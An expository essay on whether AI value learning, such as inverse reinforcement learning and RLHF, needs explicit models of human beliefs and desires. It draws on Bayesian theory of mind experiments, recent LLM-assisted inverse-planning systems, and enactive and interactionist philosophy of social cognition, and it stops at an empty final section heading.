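# Does value learning require AI to represent human mental states explicitly?

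## What is being asked, and what counts as representing a mental state?

Value learning is any method by which a machine learns what people want from evidence, instead of working from a fixed objective. One motive for it is the worry that a superintelligent machine "will act as programmed", however badly the program fits its makers' intentions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave this warning in *New report* (2015), which accompanied the release of a technical paper by Nate Soares. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) observes that researchers mostly infer values from behaviour, although people care about much more than their actions can show.

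Behaviour is also awkward evidence because what a person does depends on both what she wants and what she believes. Suppose Ana thinks the coffee is in the left cupboard, but while she was out, someone moved it to the right cupboard and put tea in its place. A household robot that saw the swap now sees her open the left cupboard. What should it conclude she wants?

If the robot goes by what is actually in the cupboard, it will conclude that she wants tea. If it goes by what she thinks is there, it will conclude that she wants coffee and that it should help by pointing to the right. Her reach is equally consistent with both conclusions, because she would open the same door if she wanted coffee and had missed the swap or if she wanted tea and knew about it. She may also have reached for the wrong door by mistake.

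Ana's case resembles the false-belief task from psychology. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Wimmer and a colleague introduced the task in 1983 to find out at what age children understand other people's beliefs. In the best-known version, a boy called Maxi is away when his chocolate moves from one cupboard to another, and the child has to say where Maxi will look for it. Maxi now has a false belief about its location, so a child who considers only where the chocolate really is gives the wrong answer. The child knows what Maxi wants and has to predict where he will look. Ana's robot has the reverse task of working out what she wants from where she looks.

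Theory of mind, or mindreading, is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states. The representational account holds that people understand each other by representing these states, so a machine learning what Ana wants would seem to need to do something similar. The interactionist account holds that social understanding rests mainly on perception and on skill exercised in live interaction. If that is right about people, a machine might also learn much of what Ana wants without representing her mental states. To judge whether value learning requires such representations, we first need to define "representing" and "requires", and to specify the method at the centre of the argument.

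### Inverse reinforcement learning in its simplest form

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function that would explain an agent's observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, and in value learning it is the formal stand-in for what a person wants. Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms for this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

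The usual framework is the Markov decision process, which models a person acting step by step in a world that responds. At each step the world is in some state *s*, and the person takes an action *a*. Transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) give the chance that the next state will be *s*′. The reward function R(s, a) scores each action in each state, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The person's policy π(a | s) is the probability that she takes each action in each state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is known and the machine looks for a good policy. In IRL, the machine observes the person's behavior and tries to infer the reward. Kang (2026) points out in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the problem is inverse because the data contain states, actions and next states but never rewards.

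In Ana's kitchen, the state specifies which cupboard holds the coffee and which holds the tea. Her actions are to open the left door or the right one, and under the transition probabilities, opening a door puts its contents within reach. The reward function assigns a higher number to either coffee or tea, and the robot has to find out which.

To get from the reach to the reward, the robot needs a behaviour model, an assumed link from a person's goals and beliefs to what she does. Perfect choice is too strict, since one slip would refute every sensible hypothesis about her. The standard choice is therefore the Boltzmann rule, which *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) traces to work by Luce in 1959. It makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × expected value), or in full:

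P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, a′)), summing over all available actions a′.

Here Q(s, a) is the expected value of the action, meaning its immediate reward plus discounted expected future rewards. β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that she chooses at random when β = 0 and always takes the best action as β grows without limit. In between, the odds of choosing one action over another depend only on β and the difference in their values. If one action is worth one unit more than another, β = 1 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1 in its favour, and β = 3 gives about 20 to 1.

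The learner then uses this choice rule and Bayes' theorem to infer the reward function from the person's behaviour. For each candidate reward function, it multiplies the candidate's prior probability by the probability that a person with that reward would have acted as this person did. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) show in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that when β is very large, each observed choice becomes a hard constraint, so whatever the person picked must be worth at least as much as everything she passed over. The method works at scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a model with 360 million parameters that researchers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. It improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

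The mathematics of the Boltzmann rule does not require us to read it as a small theory of the mind, with β measuring how clear-headed somebody is. Kang proves that two different accounts of a person lead to the same choice probabilities. In one, she always chooses her best option, but passing preferences that no observer can see change which option is best. In the other, she places some value on varying her behaviour. If the scales are matched, nobody could tell the two apart from a record of states and actions.

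Beliefs affect the expected value Q through its probabilities, which strictly should be the person's own, since she acts on what she expects. Rawat and Rust note the common but strong assumption, which economists call rational expectations, that her subjective probabilities match the real ones. A plain Markov decision process also assumes that the agent's beliefs about the current state are always accurate, as Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, which treats reward as the counterpart of desire. To allow for inaccurate beliefs about the state, we give the agent a belief distribution b(s), the probability she assigns to each state. For a single choice like Ana's, the expected value of opening a door becomes Σ b(s)·R(s, a), the average reward over what she thinks might be behind it.

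So the simplest form of IRL already attributes beliefs to Ana, all of them true. With β high and b(s) fixed to the actual contents of the cupboards, her reach is effectively proof that she prefers tea to coffee.

A lower β weakens the conclusion because the robot can treat the reach as a slip. But slips would scatter Ana's choices between the doors, whereas a false belief sends her to the left every time until she looks inside. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) make this argument against treating all human error as noise. Their example is a man who smokes every day while wishing he could quit. A model might predict his smoking very well and still be wrong about what he values.

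Reinforcement learning from human feedback applies the same rule to learn a reward model from human comparisons. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) sets out the standard version, in which a person picks the better of two model outputs and the learner fits a reward function that makes her picks likely. Jeon and colleagues explain that comparisons differ from demonstrations mainly in the alternatives. In a comparison the person sees both options, while in a demonstration the learner has to assume that she chose from everything she could have done.

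### Four things that "representing mental states" can mean

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, could not agree on one definition of representation. In *Use and usability*, they separate four features that different fields care about: an internal state may carry information about something, that information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a format that the rest of the system can use, and the system may actually use it. A state can have some of these features without the others. For example, the signals leaving the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process them much further before it can act on that information. A machine might have any of four grades of representation of other people's minds.

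The most demanding is an explicit model, which has separate, identifiable variables for a person's beliefs and desires and uses them in inference. Evans and colleagues built one that describes an agent by a belief distribution, a utility function, and settings for noise and impatience, and infers all of them together from the agent's path around a small grid of restaurants. In one example, a noodle shop is closed and the agent may not know it. If she strongly believes the shop is open, her route is best explained by her also liking noodles, but if she does not think it is open, her route is no evidence about whether she likes them. Ana's problem is the same, with a cupboard in place of the shop. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, included a variable for a different kind of mistake, a user's wrong idea of how her actions affect the world, and reported more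 accurate inferences about her intent in simulations and in a study with 12 participants. According to Bayesian theory of mind, a leading representational account, people infer each other's mental states in much the same way.

A system can also model a person's beliefs or desires implicitly, carrying and using information about them even though no one gave it a variable for them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave false-belief stories to two fairly small language models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, and trained linear probes on their internal activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether information can be read from a network's internal state. The probes could separate what the character believed from what the reader knew. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found something similar in LLaVA-Next-Video,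 which takes in video as well as text.

Showing that a network implicitly represents a belief takes more than reading the belief out of its activations. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria proposed by the philosopher Harding, including that the activations carry information about the thing represented and that the system uses that information in doing its task. A successful probe is evidence for the first criterion, but testing the second requires intervening on the network. In the Mistral and DeepSeek experiment, the researchers pushed the activations along the directions that the probes had found, and this changed the models' performance on theory-of-mind tasks, including tasks outside the probe's training.

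Neuroscientists often call information "explicit" when one simple further step of processing can extract it, as Baker and colleagues note. By that standard, a belief that a linear probe can read from a network is explicit. In the sense that matters for value learning, however, "explicit" means that the belief has its own variable, and the network has only an implicit model.

Predicting behaviour without representing mental states is a weaker requirement still. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compares ways for a simulated robot car to deal with a human driver. One of these, called a black box, was a small neural network that predicted the human's plan from the recent movements of both cars and the robot's own plan. Nothing in its design referred to what the driver wanted. A black box for Ana's kitchen might record only that she opens the left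 cupboard at seven each morning. Its prediction would still be right on the morning after the swap, but it would contain nothing about what she is after. Black boxes can be hard to tell from implicit models from the outside, because a network trained only to predict behaviour may come to track beliefs if that helps it predict. One has to examine its inner workings to find out.

Responsive coupling is at the far end. The machine has no model of the person and simply adjusts to her as she adjusts to it, much as a dance partner follows the pressure of a hand. In the kitchen, the robot could follow Ana's movements, notice her stop short at the sight of tea, and open the other door. Enactive writers emphasize such exchanges and use the term participatory sense-making for understanding that arises in the interaction itself. The closest example in Swamy and colleagues is their model-free learner,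 which found out by trial and error how to drive near the human without predicting her. The match is rough because such a learner may still pick up hidden regularities about people as it trains.

Baker and colleagues report an idea from philosophy that helps identify where coupling should have difficulty. Behaviour that deals only with what the senses can detect may need only the right dynamics between agent and environment. "Representation-hungry" abilities involve things that are distant, abstract or non-existent, and they are hard to explain without internal states that stand for something. The coffee in Ana's left cupboard is non-existent in this sense, but anyone can see her surprise when she opens the door.

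### Three senses of "require"

The claim that value learning requires one of these grades could mean that value learning is impossible without it, that value learning is possible without it but only with far more data or far more error, or only that the representation is convenient. Any of these senses can apply to any grade, so someone could think that named belief variables are merely convenient and still think that no system will learn people's values without at least an implicit model of their beliefs.

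Claims of impossibility depend on identifiability, which is whether even unlimited evidence of the available kind could single out the right answer. The best-known example concerns planning ability. On the podcast AXRP (2020), the host Daniel Filan asked the AI researcher Rohin Shah how to distinguish a person who pursues her goals perfectly from one who has exactly the opposite goals and pursues them as badly as possible. Shah agreed that this cannot be done without additional assumptions. The two people act identically on every occasion, so more observations would not help.

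The experiment by Swamy and colleagues concerns data and error instead. Their theory-of-mind learner assumed that the human driver was maximising some reward and used IRL to find it. When that assumption held exactly, the learner needed less data than any other method. The black-box learner did not appear to improve when it trained on recordings, or even on its own encounters with the driver, and did better only with examples of near-optimal driving. The "human" was a simulator the researchers wrote to fit the theory, so the result shows how much data a correct model of a person can save, but gives little evidence of how much an ordinary, partly wrong model would save. The learner's model was also only partly explicit. It had variables for what the driver wanted, but it assumed that she knew the robot's plan instead of representing her beliefs.

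In learning from comparisons, a reward function can be convenient without being necessary. Jeon and colleagues mention methods that fit a policy directly to people's choices between options, without recovering a reward function. Where these do as well as methods that recover one, the reward function still helps the engineer, who can inspect it or reuse it on another task.

The answer in Ana's case can depend on which sense we use. Suppose the robot sees only her reach and has to infer what she wants. She would make the same movement if she wanted coffee and had an out-of-date belief about where it was, or if she wanted tea and had a correct belief, so even a thousand recordings of that movement in the same circumstances would not favor either explanation. The robot needs other evidence, such as the fact that Ana was out during the swap, and that fact helps only if the robot can connect it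 with what she believes. But if the robot keeps watching, it sees Ana look at the tea, shut the door, open the other cupboard and take the coffee. It is then no longer impossible to tell what she wants without representing her beliefs, because a system that only records what people end up holding can infer that she wanted coffee.

That system still had to wait, but after seeing enough swaps in different kitchens, it might learn that people who were out of the room during a swap tend to end up with whatever used to be behind the first door they try. It could then point Ana to the right cupboard straight away. A robot with a variable for her belief could do this on the first morning. How much this head start matters depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do, which is little for tea but could be a lot if the cupboards held medicines. If the robot can speak, it can also ask Ana whether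 she would like tea or coffee, and a belief variable might then only help its designers understand why it asked.

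## How do representational accounts explain understanding other people?

The usual definition of theory of mind comes from a paper about a chimpanzee, in which Premack and Woodruff (1978) applied the term to any creature that attributes mental states to itself or others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because a creature that attributes them can use them to predict behaviour.

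Premack and Woodruff showed their chimpanzee, Sarah, short videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas that hung too high or lay outside his cage. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. She was right 21 times out of 24, and all three errors came on one problem, in which the actor had to unload cement blocks from a box before he could move it. They thought that Sarah had understood what the actor wanted and had assumed that he knew how to get it. But she might instead have recognised a familiar sequence of events and picked the photograph that completed it, or put herself in the actor's place and picked what she would have done. Premack and Woodruff accepted that this experiment could not settle which explanation was right, and versions of all three now compete as accounts of how people understand each other.

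### Theory and simulation

Overgaard and Michael (2015), in *The Interactive Turn in Social Cognition Research*, compare the two main representational accounts using a simple case. You hear that an acquaintance has just suffered an injustice. When you run into her, you see that she is flushed and frowning, and you conclude that she is angry.

According to theory-theory, you reached this conclusion by applying general knowledge about people. You knew that people who have suffered an injustice tend to be angry, as do people who frown, and you combined these generalisations with what you had heard and seen. Theory-theorists agree on this explanation but disagree about where the knowledge comes from. In the child-as-scientist version, children acquire it by observing people and testing their ideas about them, much as scientists do. In the modular version, it belongs to a specialised mental system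 that becomes active at some point in development.

According to simulation theory, you imagine suffering the same injustice as the other person, or making the same face, and work out how you would feel. You then attribute that feeling to them, without needing the generalisations.

Simulating another person works best when they resemble you. If you predict an acquaintance's reaction to an injustice by imagining your own, you have to adjust the simulation if she rarely loses her temper or has not yet heard about the injustice. To do that, you already need to know something about her mind. Premack and Woodruff noted in a footnote that working out what you would do if you were a three-year-old requires knowing what a three-year-old knows, which seems to be the same as having a theory of mind.

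A household robot could use either method. It could store generalisations about what people do when they want coffee, or it could run its own planner with Ana's goals and beliefs in place of its own. Either way, it would need a way to register that Ana thinks the coffee is on the left.

### Bayesian theory of mind

Bayesian theory of mind puts this kind of reasoning into mathematical form. It starts with a planning model, which takes a person's beliefs and desires and gives the probability of each thing she might do. An observer who sees what she did can then use Bayes' theorem to work backwards:

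P(belief, desire | actions) ∝ P(actions | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

The terms on the right are the behaviour model and the prior, as in IRL, but each candidate explanation is now a belief paired with a desire. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer computes the product for every pair and then scales the results so they add up to one.

Suppose the robot thinks Ana is equally likely to want coffee or tea. It knows she was out during the swap, so it puts the probability that she still thinks the coffee is on the left at 0.9. It also assumes that, 95 per cent of the time, she opens the door she thinks has the drink she wants. Ana then opens the left door.

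| She wants | She thinks the left cupboard holds | Prior | Chance of opening left | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Coffee | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| Coffee | Tea | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Tea | Coffee | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Tea | Tea | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The robot should be 86 per cent confident that she wants coffee. If it had assumed her beliefs were true, the same reach would have made it 95 per cent confident that she wanted tea.

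In this calculation, evidence about what Ana wanted also changes the estimate of what she believed. If she now says she wanted tea, the probability that she had missed the swap falls from 90 per cent to about 32 per cent, because someone who wants tea and opens the left door probably knows the tea is there.

The equation is compatible with both theory-theory, in which the behaviour model consists of stored generalisations about people, and simulation theory, in which the model is the observer's own planner running on someone else's beliefs and desires.

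### The food-truck experiment

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) compared the Bayesian model with human judgements. Participants watched animations of a hungry student, drawn as a triangle, walking around a campus in search of lunch. The campus has three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spots for them. The student can see the near spot when he leaves his office, but a building hides the far one.

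In one scenario, the student sees the Korean truck in the near spot, walks past it and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants judged that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. The Mexican truck is not in the scene, so an observer could not reach this answer by assuming that people want whatever they walk towards.

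The experiment had 78 scenarios, which differed in the trucks, the buildings, the starting point and the path. For each one, 16 participants rated on seven-point scales how much the student liked each truck and how strongly he had believed, before setting off, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. The researchers analysed 73 scenarios and left out five in which the student's path made no sense for a rational agent.

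In the Bayesian model, the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs, and chooses his steps by the Boltzmann rule, with a small penalty for each step. The model starts with a roughly even prior over many combinations of tastes and initial beliefs and computes how well each combination would explain the student's path.

The researchers compared the model with three rivals. TrueBelief assumes that the student already knows where every truck is. NoCost assumes that walking takes him no effort, so a long detour is not evidence of a strong desire. MotionHeuristic uses ten fitted weights to convert his movements towards or away from each truck directly into ratings, without modelling his mind. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers repeatedly fitted every model to some of the scenarios and tested it on the rest. The table gives the correlation between each model's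 ratings and the participants' average ratings.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian theory of mind | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 |

TrueBelief could not predict the belief ratings at all, and its desire ratings were worse too. A student who knew where the trucks were would have no reason to walk behind the building and come back, so the model cannot explain the most informative part of his path. Modelling beliefs therefore helps reproduce human judgements about desires, even when only the desires are of interest.

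The belief ratings alone are much weaker evidence for the Bayesian model, since MotionHeuristic predicted them about as well. Baker and colleagues reply that the heuristic's predictions fell mostly into two clusters and captured little of the finer variation in people's answers. Their second experiment provides a better argument. Its 176 participants knew which food the student preferred but could not see the food carts, and had to infer each cart's location from his search. The Bayesian model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, compared with 0.63 for TrueBelief, 0.61 for MotionHeuristic and 0.46 for NoCost, even though the researchers had given the heuristic 48 new weights for the task.

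The high correlation for desires also mostly reflects differences between types of scenario. The 73 scenarios fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back, and people's desire ratings hardly varied within a type. Once the researchers controlled for type, the model's predictions had almost no correlation with those ratings (0.07). The corresponding correlation for beliefs was 0.28, so the model captured some of the differences in belief ratings within a type.

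All of these figures measure agreement with other observers. The triangle has no real food preferences, so nobody can check whether the participants judged them correctly, whereas a value learner has to be right about an actual person. Ho and Griffiths (2021) point out in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* that real people often violate the rationality assumption these models depend on. Baker and colleagues suggest that observers may overestimate how rational others are. If so, a machine that judged people exactly as we do would make the same mistakes.

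### Is theory of mind a kind of inverse reinforcement learning?

*Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* (Jara-Ettinger, 2019) argues that inferring other people's mental states is roughly equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning. A person's beliefs correspond to a model of the world, her desires to a reward function, and her intentions to a policy. An observer predicts her actions by running a planner forwards from her beliefs and desires, and explains her actions by running it in reverse. In one of the paper's examples, a friend fails to turn up for coffee. You remember that the café has a second branch next to her office, and realise that she is probably there, wondering where you are.

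He defines IRL broadly, as recovering both the reward function and the agent's model of the world. In the standard problem, as Ruiz-Serra and Harré describe it, only the reward is unknown, and the learner assumes the agent's beliefs are true. If you made the same assumption about the absent friend, you would take it that she knew which branch you had in mind, and you would naturally conclude that she did not want to see you.

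The standard version of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is close to the TrueBelief model, which could not predict people's belief ratings. Theory of mind resembles the less common versions of IRL that infer people's beliefs as well as their preferences, such as the model Evans and colleagues built for their restaurant grid.

Jara-Ettinger describes several ways even these versions fall short of human understanding. They usually represent a belief as a probability for every possible state of the world, whereas people reason about much smaller pieces of what someone believes. If Sally sips from a coffee cup and spits out old wine, we infer that she did not know about the wine, without considering whether she knows the speed of sound. He suggests that we assume others share most of our beliefs, and that we keep track only of the differences that matter.

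Reward functions are also a crude way to represent desires. A person may enjoy coffee only after eating, or like coffee with sugar but neither on its own, and a single number attached to "has coffee" cannot express this. Researchers disagree about what the reward function represents, and different models have used it for goals, desires and intentions. Most IRL also assumes that everyone turns beliefs and desires into actions in the same way, although some people are more forgetful or impatient than others. These gaps matter for value learning because the machine has to get right both what a person wants and how it shows in her behaviour.

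### Does a good fit show how people do it?

A model can match people's judgements without working the way they do. Baker and colleagues say that their claim is about what people compute, not the steps they take to compute it. Their program considers all combinations of belief and desire at once. A person might instead start with no view about what the student believed, use his whole path to infer what he wanted, and only then infer what he must have expected. Both procedures could give similar answers while representing different things along the way.

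There is also some evidence that people take shortcuts. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018) compared full inverse planning with a version that adds a bias about how predictable a plan is. The biased version matched participants' judgements better. Full inverse planning became less accurate as the tasks grew more complex, but the biased version did not. Since the biased version is still a form of inverse planning, this result is stronger evidence against people doing the exact calculation than against their using inverse planning at all.

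Premack and Woodruff accepted that expectations in very familiar situations may come from simple association. People can also often predict each other from scripts, such as the usual order of events in a restaurant. Infants seem to expect others to take efficient routes to their goals, which suggests that part of Baker and colleagues' planning model develops early, although they tested only adults.

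In the food-truck study, people's judgements about what the student wanted depended on what he could see and what he might have expected, and a model that ignored these factors predicted the judgements less well. A system with separate variables for belief and desire would show this dependence, but so might a neural network that had learned it without such variables.

### The cost of considering every possibility

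The computation needed for full inverse planning grows very quickly. The observer has to work out what a person would do under every combination of goal and belief, and each combination is a separate planning problem. A kitchen with ten objects, each of which could be in any of five places, has almost ten million possible arrangements, and a belief assigns a probability to every one. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that optimal planning of this kind is intractable in general, though approximate methods could already handle problems with millions of states.

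An observer can infer a person's goals with less computation by assuming that the person does not plan everything in advance. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models people as planning a little way ahead and replanning as they go, so the observer has to extend each hypothetical plan only when a new action comes in.

Another option is to train a neural network to infer mental states directly from behaviour. According to Jara-Ettinger, the leading network of this kind in 2019 needed 32 million examples to infer goals as well as a six-month-old baby does. A baby who learned the same way would need almost 175,000 labelled examples a day. He proposed using a network to generate a few plausible explanations quickly and a full planning model to evaluate them.

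Several recent systems divide the work in a similar way, but use a language model instead of the specialised network. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to propose 20 hypotheses about a diner's tastes and estimate how likely each action would be under each hypothesis. The system then combined these estimates arithmetically using Bayes' rule. In their version of the food-truck story, the diner walks towards a Japanese restaurant, finds it closed, and goes back to a Chinese one. The combined system gave 48 per cent probability to the hypothesis that he liked Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. GPT-4o alone gave it 1 per cent when asked directly and 12 per cent when prompted to reason step by step. With two other reasoning prompts, it favoured Chinese food as the diner's first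 choice, matching the restaurant where he ended up.

*AutoToM*, a system by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), also selects which mental states to model. It starts with as few variables as possible and adds others, such as a goal or a belief, when the gain in certainty justifies the extra computation. In one test story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them while she is not looking, and she then starts arranging them. The system is asked whether she thinks the roses are fresh. Its first model included what she might have seen and believed, but not her goal or actions, and gave a 50 per cent probability that she did. The system therefore added her goal and actions, which allowed it to take into account that she was arranging the roses.

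Across five sets of theory-of-mind questions, AutoToM averaged 81 per cent accuracy, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-4o alone and 83 per cent when the researchers chose the variables by hand. A variant that always included goals, observations and beliefs needed much more computation and did poorly on questions that did not suit that structure. These results suggest that a machine can often leave beliefs out, provided it can detect when they are needed. AutoToM's test for this favours confident answers whether or not they are right, and Zhang and colleagues report that the system sometimes misses a relevant variable.

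In these two systems the language model also supplies the behaviour model. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives the language model a smaller role. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turned a task's instructions and pictures into a formal description of the world and the agent, and a separate planning program did the inference. On the original food-truck animations, the system's correlation with human ratings was 0.80 for beliefs and 0.75 for desires. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 0.52 and 0.45 by itself. When Gemini did the inference from its own formal description, without the planning program, the correlations fell to 0.03 and 0.19. Explicit variables for belief and desire were therefore little help to Gemini without a reliable way to reason with them. Newer language models may need less help, and the system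 works only on simple grids and needs a list of the possible actions.

Methods that need less computation remain attractive for robots. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) keeps explicit hypotheses about a person's goal and belief but uses a language model to estimate how likely each action would be under them. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot and a person build something together while seeing it from different sides. A language model predicts what the person would do under each possible goal, and the robot compares these predictions with what she actually does, so it doesn't have to compute a complete optimal plan for every goal.

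Such a robot has an explicit variable for what the person wants, but its assumptions about how wants lead to actions are now implicit in the language model. An engineer can see which goal the robot assigns the highest probability but may have trouble finding out why. If the language model's estimates of how people with a certain goal behave are wrong, Bayes' rule will carry the error into the robot's conclusion. Zhang and colleagues found that these estimates can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar, as they would be if the robot had to decide whether Ana wanted coffee or only wanted to check that there was some left.

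## How do enactive and interactionist accounts explain it?

In the food-truck experiment, people judged a hungry student they could watch, but they could not ask him what he wanted for lunch or affect where he walked. Interactionists think such cases are a poor model of ordinary social life, where the people we try to understand are usually responding to us at the same time. Gallagher (2008), in *Understanding Others*, objects that the dominant theories assume an "unbridgeable gap" between two minds. This makes interaction look like another version of the problem of other minds, when it might be part of the answer.

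### Seeing what someone feels

Gallagher calls his view interaction theory. A central part of it is direct perception, the claim that we can often see what other people feel or intend without working it out. Overgaard and Michael report that he compares this with recognising your own car. You just see your car, without first seeing a red shape and then concluding that it is your car. In the same way, when you run into the acquaintance who has suffered an injustice, you see that she is angry, without using a generalisation about people who frown or imagining an injustice of your own.

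Schönherr (2016) explains in *What's so Special About Interaction in Social Cognition?* that Gallagher attributes everyday interaction to two groups of quick, unconscious abilities. Primary intersubjectivity includes following someone's gaze, detecting their emotions and recognising that their actions have a goal. Secondary intersubjectivity also involves the surroundings, as when two people attend to the same object and each picks up how the other feels about it. On Gallagher's view, reasoning about beliefs and desires is slow and conscious, and people turn to it mainly when someone's behaviour puzzles them.

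Overgaard and Michael doubt that direct perception competes with the older theories. The simulation theorists Jane Heal and Robert Gordon have both allowed for it, and Peter Carruthers, who defends a modular theory-theory, writes that we often see a person "as pleased at a compliment". Theory-theory and simulation theory can both explain the unconscious processing that produces a perception, and a perception can feel immediate even if it took a lot of processing. A robot's vision software might label Ana's face "surprised" in a few milliseconds, but we couldn't infer from that speed how the network arrived at the label.

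In *The interactive brain hypothesis*, Di Paolo and De Jaegher (2012) offer interactionists a reply by distinguishing what a whole person does from the mechanisms that make it possible, much as winning a car race differs from having a powerful engine. They argue that even when someone does interpret another person, we should not assume that the interpreter's brain is performing miniature inferences or simulations. This warning is fair, but it leaves open what the brain does instead.

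Beliefs are a harder case than emotions. Overgaard and Michael doubt that anyone could see your belief that Noah was not the only person who could have survived the flood. Ana's belief about the coffee is much simpler, but it is no easier to see in her face as she crosses the kitchen.

### Learning to explain people through stories

According to Hutto's narrative practice hypothesis, explaining people's actions by their beliefs and desires is a skill that children acquire fairly late. They learn it by hearing stories about people who act for reasons and discussing what the characters know, feel and want. In *Little Red Riding Hood*, for example, a girl acts on her belief that the wolf is her grandmother. Hutto thinks that children who master such stories learn to make sense of people without storing a theory of the mind or learning to simulate other minds.

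He argues that we don't need the skill for most purposes. In familiar situations we already know what to expect of each other, and treating someone as a system of inner causes to be predicted and controlled would make her a "foreign body".

Overgaard and Michael agree that stories probably help children understand minds, but they doubt that what children learn from them is purely practical. Real situations always differ from the stories, so a child who remembered only particular stories could not deal with new situations. She must have learned something general about how beliefs and desires lead to actions, which looks like the knowledge theory-theorists have in mind. Hutto's defenders would have to explain how she handles new cases without abstracting any principles. They could answer that her general knowledge is spread through a trained skill, as in a neural network with an implicit model,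 and never takes the form of separate principles. But then Hutto's hypothesis would rule out mainly explicit knowledge, and a theory-theorist could accept that.

Schönherr adds that our rarely being aware of working out people's beliefs gives Hutto little support, because we are also rarely aware of recalling stories about people.

### Participatory sense-making

De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007) think in *Participatory Sense-Making* that Gallagher did not go far enough, because seeing anger in a face is still something one person does alone. They compare such theories to *Rear Window*, Hitchcock's film about a man who watches his neighbours from his apartment. They point out that babies become upset when a live video of their mother switches to a recording, although her face is just as expressive.

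De Jaegher and Di Paolo's own account starts from the enactive idea of sense-making. A living thing consists of processes that sustain one another and would otherwise run down. They call such a system autonomous. Because it can fail to sustain itself, some things in its surroundings are good or bad for it, and it makes sense of the world by acting on these differences.

Enactive accounts define social interaction as "the regulated coupling between at least two autonomous agents". Coupling means that what each agent does affects the other. The agents must regulate aspects of the coupling itself, so that it becomes "an emergent autonomous organization in the domain of relational dynamics". They must also remain autonomous, although the interaction may widen or narrow the scope of their autonomy.

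People who warm each other at a crowded bus stop are coupled, but they are not interacting socially, because nobody is regulating the exchange of heat. Strangers who collide in the street begin to interact socially when one starts adjusting to the other. A conversation is a social interaction from the beginning, because the speakers jointly control its topic, course and end.

An interaction can also sustain itself against the wishes of everyone in it. Suppose two people meet in a narrow corridor and both step to the same side, then both step to the other, and are still in each other's way. Each sidestep keeps them face to face, which makes another matching sidestep likely. Neither person intends this, and De Jaegher and Di Paolo conclude that one person's intentions alone can't explain it.

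Because both parties must stay autonomous, the definition excludes cases in which one becomes a mere object. In couple dancing, the follower agrees to follow but still moves herself. If she gave up her autonomy entirely, her partner would be carrying her around like a doll. By this definition, torture and coercion stop being social once they break the victim's autonomy.

When people interact in this way, they can coordinate how they make sense of things as well as how they move, and they may arrive at meanings that neither would have reached alone. De Jaegher and Di Paolo call this participatory sense-making. One of their examples is a conversation over a video link with a delay. Speaker A praises a presentation, hears nothing for a moment, and adds that it was good "if you're into that kind of work". Speaker B, who may have agreed with the original praise, then gives a lukewarm answer. A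 pause caused by the equipment changed what both of them said about the presentation and perhaps what they thought of it.

Examples like this raise a problem for value learning even when no one has a false belief, because IRL looks for a reward function that a person already has. Di Paolo and De Jaegher hold that people's mental states are often not settled before an interaction, and that the interaction can change or even create them. If Ana has no preference about what to drink until the robot offers her something, the robot has no earlier preference to discover, and how it makes the offer may affect her answer.

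Ana and her robot probably could not have a social interaction in the full sense of the definition. She is autonomous, but the robot's parts do not sustain one another as the processes in a living body do. An engineer could still borrow the idea of mutual adjustment without accepting the rest of the enactive theory, but could not then assume that everything De Jaegher and Di Paolo claim about interaction between people also holds for the machine.

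### Context, enabling condition or constituent?

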